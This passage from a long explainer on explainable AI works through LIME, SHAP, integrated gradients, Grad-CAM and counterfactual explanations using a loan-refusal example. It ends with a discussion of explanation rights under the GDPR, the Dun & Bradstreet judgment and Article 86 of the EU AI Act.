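| Affected person, such as a loan applicant | Contest the decision or change it | Spot improper grounds, change the outcome | The person identifies a ground that really influenced the decision and can challenge it, or makes a change that reverses the decision |
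| Scientist | Learn about the world through a model | Describe the rule at work, predict new cases | The explanation suggests a hypothesis that holds up in evidence independent of the model |

The same explanation can be useful to one person and useless to another. A developer would welcome an accurate explanation of how the X-ray network relied on the word "portable", but a scientist would learn nothing about disease from it.

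Scientists need the explanation to match the model and the model to match the world. *Put it to the Test* therefore argues that explanation methods can provide scientific understanding if scientists embed them suitably in a research process. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, treats scientific understanding as a skill that AI tools can improve in their users. On that view, a scientist who can only repeat what the tool produced has gained little understanding.

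An affected person may need more than information about the model. If April learns that the system marked her down for a gap in employment, she knows the reason but not whether it was fair. Somebody at the company has to justify using that criterion, because a description of the network can't show that it is fair.

The table omits greater trust because it is an improvement only when the model is trustworthy. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 59% wanted to enhance trust, the same share wanted to understand patterns in data, and 53% wanted to debug models. Only 12% had run user studies, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, but it suggests that many people who use explanations to build trust have not checked whether the explanations justify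 it.

### Can an unfaithful explanation be useful?

If explanations are for people to use, perhaps they need not be faithful as long as they work. Miller notes that a convincing explanation might in some cases do more than a truer one to make someone trust a system, but this mainly serves whoever wants the system to be trusted. A better argument is that an inaccurate explanation may still help people predict what a model will do.

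Miller reports some evidence for this from Kulesza and colleagues, who gave people song recommendations with explanations of varying quality. Explanations that were both accurate and complete helped people understand the system best, though they took more effort to use. When the two qualities conflicted, completeness helped more than accuracy. Baer and colleagues likewise suggest that people may learn much from imperfect explanations until the errors pass some threshold.

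*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) narrows the gap between usefulness and faithfulness by using prediction to test both. It defines an explanation as faithful if people who see it get better at predicting the model's outputs on related inputs. Whether an explanation counts as faithful therefore depends heavily on which inputs count as related. In Rudin's example, the false explanation that a model uses race would help people predict its outputs in ordinary cases, but it would fail if the test included pairs of people who differed only in race.

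Critics of unfaithful explanations worry about this kind of change in conditions. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with high debt or low income. Of its 100 applicants, 60 have neither, 30 have both, and 10 have only high debt. The explanation "the lender refuses people with high debt and approves everyone else" predicts all 100 decisions correctly, even though it omits income. Then a relief scheme clears the debts of 20 of the 30 applicants with both high debt and low income. The lender still refuses these 20 for low income, but the explanation now predicts approval, so its accuracy falls to 80%.

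A person who acts on an explanation can cause this failure even without a relief scheme. An applicant who pays off a debt breaks the link between debt and income that made the explanation look accurate. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be good enough for someone who only wants to forecast decisions on cases like those already seen, but usually not for someone who wants to change a decision or repair a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly hold that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but insufficient, since a correct explanation can still be too coarse to help.

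Language models have sharpened the dispute because their self-explanations are easy to read but hard to verify. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes these explanations as "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", and argues that researchers should judge them partly by what people can do with them. It proposes comparing people's decisions with and without a self-explanation, measuring accuracy, time, workload and how often people wrongly override the model. It also proposes checking whether explanations from several models broaden a group's discussion and improve its decision.

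The paper is less radical than its slogan, since it also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation and that actionability should complement faithfulness rather than replace it. This seems to conflict with recommending explanations of doubtful faithfulness, and the paper doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Its best answer is to treat some self-explanations as arguments about the case instead of reports about the model. If a language model lists the symptoms for and against a diagnosis, a doctor can check each one against the patient's record, so the list may be valuable however the model reached its diagnosis. An auditor can't use the list this way to find out whether the model relied on the patient's race, because the record contains no evidence of how the model reached its answer.

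## Scoring the input features: LIME, SHAP and gradient methods

A feature attribution explains one output by giving each input feature a score for its contribution. The features may be the facts in a loan application, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt. The score is usually positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it. Software often shows the scores as a bar chart or as colours over an image.

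A feature's contribution is the difference between the model's output with the feature and its output without it, so every method has to define what it means for a feature to be absent. A baseline is a reference input that represents this absence. The refused loan applicant has high debt and low income, so a natural baseline is a person with neither, D = 0 and L = 0. The lender's formula, R = D + L − DL, gives 1 for the applicant and 0 for the baseline, and the difference of 1 must be divided between debt and income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare the main ways of dividing it and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions.

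### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

LIME works in five steps:

1. Describe the input by features that a person can understand, each either present (1) or absent (0). For a text these are words. For an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off random features, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches.
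3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the features that are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

The linear model g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, f(z) is the opaque model's output and π(z) = exp(−distance²/σ²) is the weight. The width σ determines how far the neighbourhood extends. LIME also limits g to a fixed number of features, so that a person gets a short list. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. On the computers of 2016, explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

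The lending model has only four possible inputs, so sampling is unnecessary. The applicant's own case has weight 1, and each feature switched off multiplies the weight by w, a number between 0 and 1.

| High debt (D) | Low income (L) | Refusal score (R) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | w² |

Debt and income play the same role here, so they get the same coefficient, b. The fit is then an ordinary regression of R on the number of problems the applicant has, D + L. The slope is the weighted covariance, 2w²/(1 + w)³, divided by the weighted variance of D + L, 2w/(1 + w)², which gives

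b = w/(1 + w)

When w = 1, all four cases count equally and each feature scores 1/2. When w = 0.25, each scores 0.2. As w approaches 0, so do the scores, because everyone very similar to the applicant is also refused. A reader who sees "debt: 0.2" therefore needs to know the width of the neighbourhood, and Ribeiro and colleagues give no rule for choosing that width.

The fitted line can also be wrong about the case it explains. With w = 1, it gives the applicant a refusal score of 1.25, but the true score is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is strongly nonlinear even near the input, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The choice of features can also hide what affects the model's output. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches one by one will never reveal that the colour of the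 whole picture matters.

### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, produces the same kind of explanation as LIME but divides credit among the features by a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. It starts with every feature absent, adds them one at a time and measures how much each one changes the output, which is called the feature's marginal contribution. This contribution can depend on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

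The applicant's two features, debt and low income, can be added in either order. The first one added raises R from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature's average contribution is 1/2.

The general formula for feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For debt, S can be empty or contain only income, and the fraction is 1/2 each time, so the score is 1/2 × (1 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/2.

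Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always make the same contribution get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

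Lundberg and Lee prove a similar result for explanations that, like LIME's, are linear models over present and absent features. They show that LIME's usual weights can break the rule that the scores must account for the actual output, as in the 1.25 above. They also found the weights that repair it. For a copy with s of the n features present, Kernel SHAP uses

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

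where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. The weight is infinite when all features or none are present, so the fitted line must pass exactly through the input and the baseline. For the lending model this forces the two scores to add up to 1, and the regression gives 1/2 each.

The uniqueness proof shows only that Shapley values follow from the axioms, so the case for using them depends on whether the axioms are appropriate. The efficiency axiom is questionable here because the applicant had two problems, each sufficient for a refusal, and it is not obvious that their effects should be fractions that add up to one refusal.

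Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of features, and 20 features have over a million subsets. Researchers can instead estimate the values by sampling random orders of the features or by running Kernel SHAP's regression on a sample of altered copies of the input. For models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the trees' structure to calculate exact values quickly.

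### What "absent" means for correlated features

A loan model usually cannot run with the income field blank, so SHAP has to fill it in. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to do this. The simplest uses a fixed baseline value, as in the example so far. The marginal version averages the output over the incomes of people in the data, whatever the applicant's debt. The conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's known features.

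The marginal and conditional versions agree when features are independent, but can differ greatly when features are correlated. Suppose half of all applicants have both high debt and low income, and the other half have neither. A second lender's model uses only debt, f = D. Its average output is 1/2 and its output for our applicant is 1, so the scores must add up to 1/2.

| Meaning of "absent" | Score for debt | Score for low income |
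|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the conditional version, income gets half the credit although the model never reads it, because anyone who knows the applicant has a low income can infer the high debt. That is reasonable for someone asking which facts predict the decision, but it would badly mislead an auditor checking whether a model uses race, much like the false rule in Rudin's example. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version as the default for tree models.

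Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version but suggest assuming that features are independent to simplify the computation, which gives the marginal version. "The SHAP value of income" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the version.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

For a deep network, gradients take much less computation than thousands of queries. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every feature at once. Simonyan and colleagues made their saliency maps this way.

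If D and L can take values between 0 and 1, the lending model's gradients are

∂R/∂D = 1 − L and ∂R/∂L = 1 − D

and at the applicant's position, (1, 1), both are 0. This is correct, since a small change in either feature alone would have no effect. But anyone who took 0 to mean "irrelevant" would conclude that neither debt nor income had anything to do with the refusal.

This problem, called saturation, is common in deep networks because many of their outputs level off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Gradients in deep networks can also vary erratically between nearly identical inputs, which makes saliency maps look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

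Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, moves along the straight line between the two and adds up the gradients it meets:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the lending example, debt and income rise together, so D = L = α and each gradient is 1 − α. Integrating 1 − α from 0 to 1 gives each feature a score of 1/2.

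Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This is because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and completeness lets a developer check that approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. With 20 points, the lending example gives scores of 0.475 each and a total of 0.95, which is 5% short. A developer who saw a larger gap would add more points.

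Shapley's orders are also paths from the baseline to the input, but they change one feature at a time instead of all together. The two approaches agree on the lending model but can disagree on others. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one method over the other "somewhat subjective".

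Integrated gradients require access to the network's gradients but, like LIME, give two networks the same scores if their outputs always match. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue because they think attributions should not depend on implementation details.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), is a gradient method for convolutional networks, a common type of image model. Each layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where the filter's pattern appears. The last of these layers tends to respond to whole parts of objects while still preserving their locations, so Grad-CAM scores positions in that layer instead of pixels.

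To explain the score y for a class such as "cat", Grad-CAM first calculates the gradient of y with respect to each position in feature map Aₖ and averages over all positions:

αₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all positions

This is the map's importance for "cat". Grad-CAM then adds the maps together, weighted by importance, and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, which is enlarged into a heatmap covering the photograph. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for each label covers the matching animal. Earlier pixel-level methods produced sharper images, but two of the best known gave nearly the same picture for both animals.

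Grad-CAM locates the evidence in an image but doesn't identify it. If it highlights a cat, the network may have relied on the stripes, ears or outline. The scores also do not add up to the output, and averaging the gradients can lose information. If a feature map has a gradient of +1 in the left half of the image and −1 in the right half, the average is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the map zero weight even though both halves affected the score. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying each position by its own gradient. Neither method applies to the lending model, which has no image positions.

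### What "half each" tells the applicant

Paying off the debt would leave the refusal score R at 1, because low income is enough for a refusal. But the applicant might reasonably take a score of 1/2 for debt to mean that paying it off would halve R. Sarpong and Commey have found the general form of this mistake in published papers, which treat a feature's score as how much the output would change if the feature increased by one unit.

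The applicant can infer little from the number, as a different lender shows. Suppose this lender refuses only people who have both problems, so that R = DL. It also refuses our applicant, but here paying off the debt would secure the loan.

| Method | Score per feature, R = D + L − DL | Score per feature, R = DL | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | How fast does R change if this feature alone changes slightly? |
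| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much does this feature add, averaged over all orders? |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much of the rise in R comes from this feature if all features rise together? |
| LIME | w/(1 + w) | 1/(1 + w) | What slope best fits the outputs near this applicant? |

Each number in the table is correct for what its method measures. But Shapley values and integrated gradients are the same for both lenders, although removing the debt would leave R unchanged at the first lender and lower it by 1 at the second. It would not halve R at either lender. The gradient and LIME with a narrow neighbourhood do distinguish the lenders, but neither would show the applicant at the first lender that debt and income mattered at all.

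Occlusion, the oldest perturbation method, runs the model without the debt to see what would happen. A feature's score is the output on the original input minus the output with that feature removed. The applicant's debt scores 0 at the first lender and 1 at the second.

### Baselines, unrealistic inputs and unstable scores

Even for the same applicant and model, the scores depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. If the baseline is a person with high debt but a good income, that person would also be refused, so there is no difference to divide between the features and both score 0. If the lender compares the applicant with the average of the 100 applicants in the previous section, 40 of whom were refused, the marginal Shapley values are 0.3 each.

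For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-black baseline because it contains no objects. But their formula multiplies each score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel always scores 0, even in a photograph of a black cat. Sarpong and Commey think an all-zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy or an average image. They cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline from zero to the mean could flip the sign of most features' scores. However, a blurred baseline also gives a score of 0 to any area that blurring leaves unchanged.

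Most of these methods also run the model on inputs that would never occur in practice. LIME uses photographs with grey patches, and integrated gradients uses dimmed versions of the image. In the earlier example of a population where everyone has either both problems or neither, the models D, L, DL and D + L − DL make identical decisions about every person. But with the baseline D = 0 and L = 0, the Shapley values for debt and income are 1 and 0 for D, 0 and 1 for L, and 1/2 each for DL and D + L − DL. The values differ only because the calculation includes imaginary people with just one problem.

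Those scores accurately describe the four formulas, but a trained network's outputs for such people may be arbitrary, because nothing in the training data determined how it should treat them. A dishonest developer can exploit these unrealistic queries to hide discrimination. Researchers can fill in missing features with a generative model that produces realistic values, but they must then check that model too.

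LIME and sampled Shapley values can also change from run to run. In the lending example, the model refuses everyone except the person with neither problem. If LIME drew five samples at random, with repeats, from the four possible cases, it would miss that person about 24% of the time, since (3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.24. Every sample would then be a refusal, and LIME would score both features 0. If SHAP sampled 100 random orders, its estimate of 1/2 would typically be off by about 0.05, and halving that error would take four times as many orders. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Repeating the calculation with different random samples reveals this kind of error, but not the error from a badly chosen baseline, which gives the same misleading scores every time.

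Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. The items include the exact output being explained, the baseline, what counts as an "absent" feature, and the number of samples. Two methods often give different attributions for the same prediction, and without these details a reader cannot tell whether they were measuring the same thing.

### Language models, where the features are tokens

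Suppose a language model reads the application as text and writes "refused". The features are now the tokens in the prompt. For each token of its answer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher has to decide which output to explain. The simplest choice is the probability of "refused".

Deciding how to represent an absent token is harder. Deleting "high" from "debt: high" leaves an unfinished entry, and replacing it with "low" creates a different application. Huang and Chan (2026) note in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that such edits can make a text incoherent and give the model inputs unlike its training data.

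Integrated gradients have the same problem. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the method needs a baseline embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues use all zeros, though they admit this is not a valid input. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three other options: a mask token, a padding token and the average embedding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models that write one token at a time, as most do, never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. A diffusion language model learns by filling in masked tokens, so its mask token is a natural baseline.

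Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a baseline. They average over every token that could have stood in the same place, weighting each by how probable the model finds it there. The score is

A = log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

If the response has a probability of 0.6 with the full prompt and 0.15 with the token unknown, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. Because this definition of absence is conditional on the rest of the prompt, "Kong" would score close to 0 in a prompt about Hong Kong, however much the answer depended on it, since the model could guess it from "Hong". The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which are easy to get when the model runs locally but not through a chatbot.

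Gradient methods remain attractive for language models because they are fast. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly a small change in a token's embedding could affect the model's prediction. In one example, a small Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" depended most on "the South". Two versions of the method measure the effect on the model's whole next-token distribution instead of on the probability of a single word.

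Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring how far the probability of the correct next token fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations of six models and two datasets, the best of their methods caused a significantly larger fall than the best established gradient method. Integrated gradients requires much more computation than multiplying each embedding by its gradient, but clearly outperformed it in only one combination.

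*GrAInS* (2025), by contrast, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad for choosing which tokens to use in steering a model. The two studies had different purposes and compared different methods, so they don't settle which method is best in general. The models in Liu and colleagues' test had only about one to four billion weights, and replacing tokens with zeros is an unrealistic edit.

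Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM adapts the idea behind Grad-CAM, scoring tokens instead of image positions. It combines gradients with the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention alone is a poor guide because different patterns of attention can lead to the same prediction. On Llama and Mistral models, Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed the high-scoring tokens, but no method dominated when the test kept mainly those tokens.

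Outsiders can only query a closed model, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that querying becomes too expensive for long generated answers. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain how language models read financial text, suggests grouping features to reduce the computation.

Some methods score combinations of tokens as well as single ones. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few combinations matter much, so it can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods of this kind. It reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately, and it works on closed models. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many queries as *SPEX*. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs on partly masked prompts and extracts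 the important combinations from the trees.

Scoring combinations of features would also resolve the ambiguity in the lending example. For R = D + L − DL, a full list would give debt +1, low income +1 and the pair −1. For R = DL, it would give the pair +1 and nothing else. An applicant who understood the list could work out the decision in all four cases, which is not possible from scores of one half each.

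Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models a largely open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers, and it is unclear whether to score tokens, sentences or whole documents. A 1,000-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt has a million token-to-token scores. Someone has to group these scores before people can use them, and the grouping affects what people learn.

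## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the same applicant on £45,000. The explanation tells the applicant why they were refused rather than approved, which is the kind of contrastive question Miller found people usually ask.

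Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argue that none of these aims requires describing the model's internal logic. A counterfactual concerns the model and may reveal nothing about the world. If somebody trusts a colleague only because the colleague is a Capricorn, then "you would not trust them if they were a Leo" correctly explains the trust, even though a star sign is a bad reason to trust someone.

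### Searching for the nearest input

Training adjusts a network's weights. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, looking for the x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the model, y′ is the target output and d measures distance. The first term penalises an input whose output misses the target, and the second penalises one that is far from the original. The search raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to y′. A single run can get stuck on a poor solution, so Wachter and colleagues start several from random inputs and keep the best result.

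For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the median of how far people lie from the median person. Dividing by it makes a £5,000 change in income count for little if incomes vary a lot. Using absolute differences instead of squares tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance measure can completely change the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would give each student an average predicted grade. The table shows the results for three students under two distance measures.

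| Student | Actual grade average and exam score | Nearest by raw squared difference | Nearest by the MAD distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, predicted above average | 3.1 and 39.0 | 1.5 and 38.4 | 3.1 and 34.0 |
| White, predicted below average | 2.7 and 18.3 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.7 and 34.9 |
| Black, predicted below average | 3.3 and 28.0 | 5.3 and 28.9, and white | 3.3 and 33.5, and white |

Both columns use the same model. The raw distance gives one grade point the same weight as one exam point, although grades span a much smaller range, so the search mostly changes the grades and even produces an impossible average of 8.4. With the MAD distance, the search changes the exam score instead of the grades.

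The MAD formula fails when most people share the same value of a yes-or-no feature, because the feature's MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Somebody then has to choose a weight for that feature by hand.

### Both debts and income

For the refused applicant, the target is R = 0 in the lender's formula, R = D + L − DL. Suppose changing either fact adds 1 to the distance.

| Change | Refusal score (R) | Distance | λR² + distance |
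|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | λ |
| Lower debt | 1 | 1 | λ + 1 |
| Higher income | 1 | 1 | λ + 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The search changes nothing while λ is below 2 and changes both facts once λ passes 2. No single change works, whatever weights the distance gives to debt and income.

This model also shows why random starts matter. Both gradients are 0 at the applicant's position, so a search that follows them from there will never move.

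The lender can now write: "We would have approved you with lower debt and a higher income. Neither change alone would have been enough." With the second sentence, the applicant knows the decision in all four cases.

Equal Shapley values are much less informative, since they are 1/2 each both for this lender and for the one that refuses only people with both problems, R = DL. The counterfactuals differ between the lenders, which would matter to an applicant with £5,000 to spare. At the second lender, either lower debt or a higher income would be enough.

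A counterfactual leaves out a lot about a model with many features. If a lender's model uses 50 features and the nearest counterfactual changes two, the applicant learns little about the other 48 or about how the model treats people in other circumstances.

### From the nearest input to something a person can do

The nearest counterfactual may not describe a possible person. Before Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two recorded values, their search returned races of 0.3 and −0.4. Images are harder, because pixel changes too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer. These changes produce very near counterfactuals, but they are useless as explanations. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues suspected that such altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and thought that counterfactuals were not yet reliable for images.

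A realistic change may still be impossible for the person concerned. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of an applicant who would have got credit at the age of 50 or younger. Nobody can act on that, but they might be able to cancel some credit cards. Algorithmic recourse is the search for changes that a person can make. It replaces distance between inputs with the cost of actions:

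minimise cost(a) over the available actions a, such that f(x after a) is the desired output

The person who sets up the search has to decide which actions are available and how difficult each one is. Paying off £5,000 may be easy for one applicant but take three years for another. Offering several different alternatives lets applicants judge the difficulty themselves, and Wachter and colleagues recommend this in many situations.

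A further difficulty with "x after a" is that one action can change several features. Suppose the applicant finds a better-paid job and uses the extra money to clear the debt. The nearest counterfactual lists two changes, but a single action eventually causes both. Causal links can also make advice fail. If the lender's model counts months in the current job, a new job raises the applicant's income but resets the count to zero. The lender might refuse again, even though its original statement, which held everything else constant, was true.

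Recourse therefore needs a causal model of how the features affect one another. Wachter and colleagues instead treat the features as independent, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. Independence is also a reasonable assumption if the applicant only wants to check the file for mistakes, since a clerk can mistype an income without changing anything else. But it is a poor assumption for advice. In one of their examples, a patient learns that a diabetes model would have given a risk score of 0.51 if the patient's insulin level had been 154.3, but a patient cannot simply set an insulin level.

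### Ties, retraining and convenient answers

Many counterfactuals can be equally close. The lender with R = DL already has two. If an applicant has ten problems and the lender tolerates seven, fixing any three is enough, so there are 120 equally short explanations. The model does not determine which one the lender should send.

Advice can also become outdated. Wachter and colleagues tie it to "the current decision-making model". An applicant who earns £30,000 might need two years to reach the required £45,000, and by then the lender may have retrained the model and raised the threshold to £48,000. The explanation was faithful when the lender gave it, but the applicant who relied on it still gets no loan. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would be wary of doing so if applicants could meet the condition without becoming more likely to repay, for instance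 by cancelling a card they never used.

The choice among true counterfactuals also gives a lender room to pick a convenient one. Suppose a model approves white applicants who earn at least £35,000 and black applicants who earn at least £45,000. It refuses a black applicant on £40,000. Two statements are true:

- The lender would have approved the applicant on £45,000.
- The lender would have approved the applicant if they were white.

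The first statement is useful advice, but it hides the discrimination. A recourse search would always choose it, because a sensible designer would not let the search change race. This restriction makes counterfactuals useful as advice but poor at exposing unfair treatment. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, and here only the second statement provides such information.

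Wachter and colleagues saw a version of this in their law school data. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on it. Those for white students, from the same network, did not mention race. So a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect on the decision. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics will probably work better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias. At a minimum, an auditor should repeat the search with race allowed to vary, though even this fails if the model uses a proxy for race, such as a postcode.

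### The right to an explanation in European law

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and to information about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. This entitlement covers at least decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. For many of these decisions, Article 22(3) also gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome.

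The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores for checking.

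The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. The main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Five of its findings matter most for explanation methods:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.
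- The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests case by case.

In the one paragraph of the judgment that discusses counterfactuals, the Court writes that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says this could be appropriate. The Court therefore allows for counterfactual explanations but does not require them or guarantee that one will be enough. Langenbucher's *Explainable AI as a Component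 of Building Trust* also concludes that they might be useful for credit scoring along the lines of the judgment.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter, so an invented reason would not meet the standard, even if it were convincing. However, the judgment does not specify how closely an approximation such as LIME must match the model, and *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026) notes that the Court left open what counts as meaningful. Because a convenient counterfactual is true, it is harder to rule out than an invented reason.

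### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for one category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR provisions, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover decisions by a human official who relies on a model's output.

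It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on classifying and regulating Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The postponement affects credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

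The amended Article 113 does not postpone Article 86, so on its face Article 86 has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make an Annex III system high-risk do not apply yet. It is unclear from the wording of Article 113 whether anyone can invoke the right before December 2027. A company could argue that nobody can, and a claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

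The refused loan applicant may not need Article 86. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, asks how much scope the GDPR leaves for Article 86 after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. Górski argues that for consumer credit, Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. That provision lets consumers get a clear explanation of a credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the processing alone does not decide the case.

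### Whether technical explanations are enough

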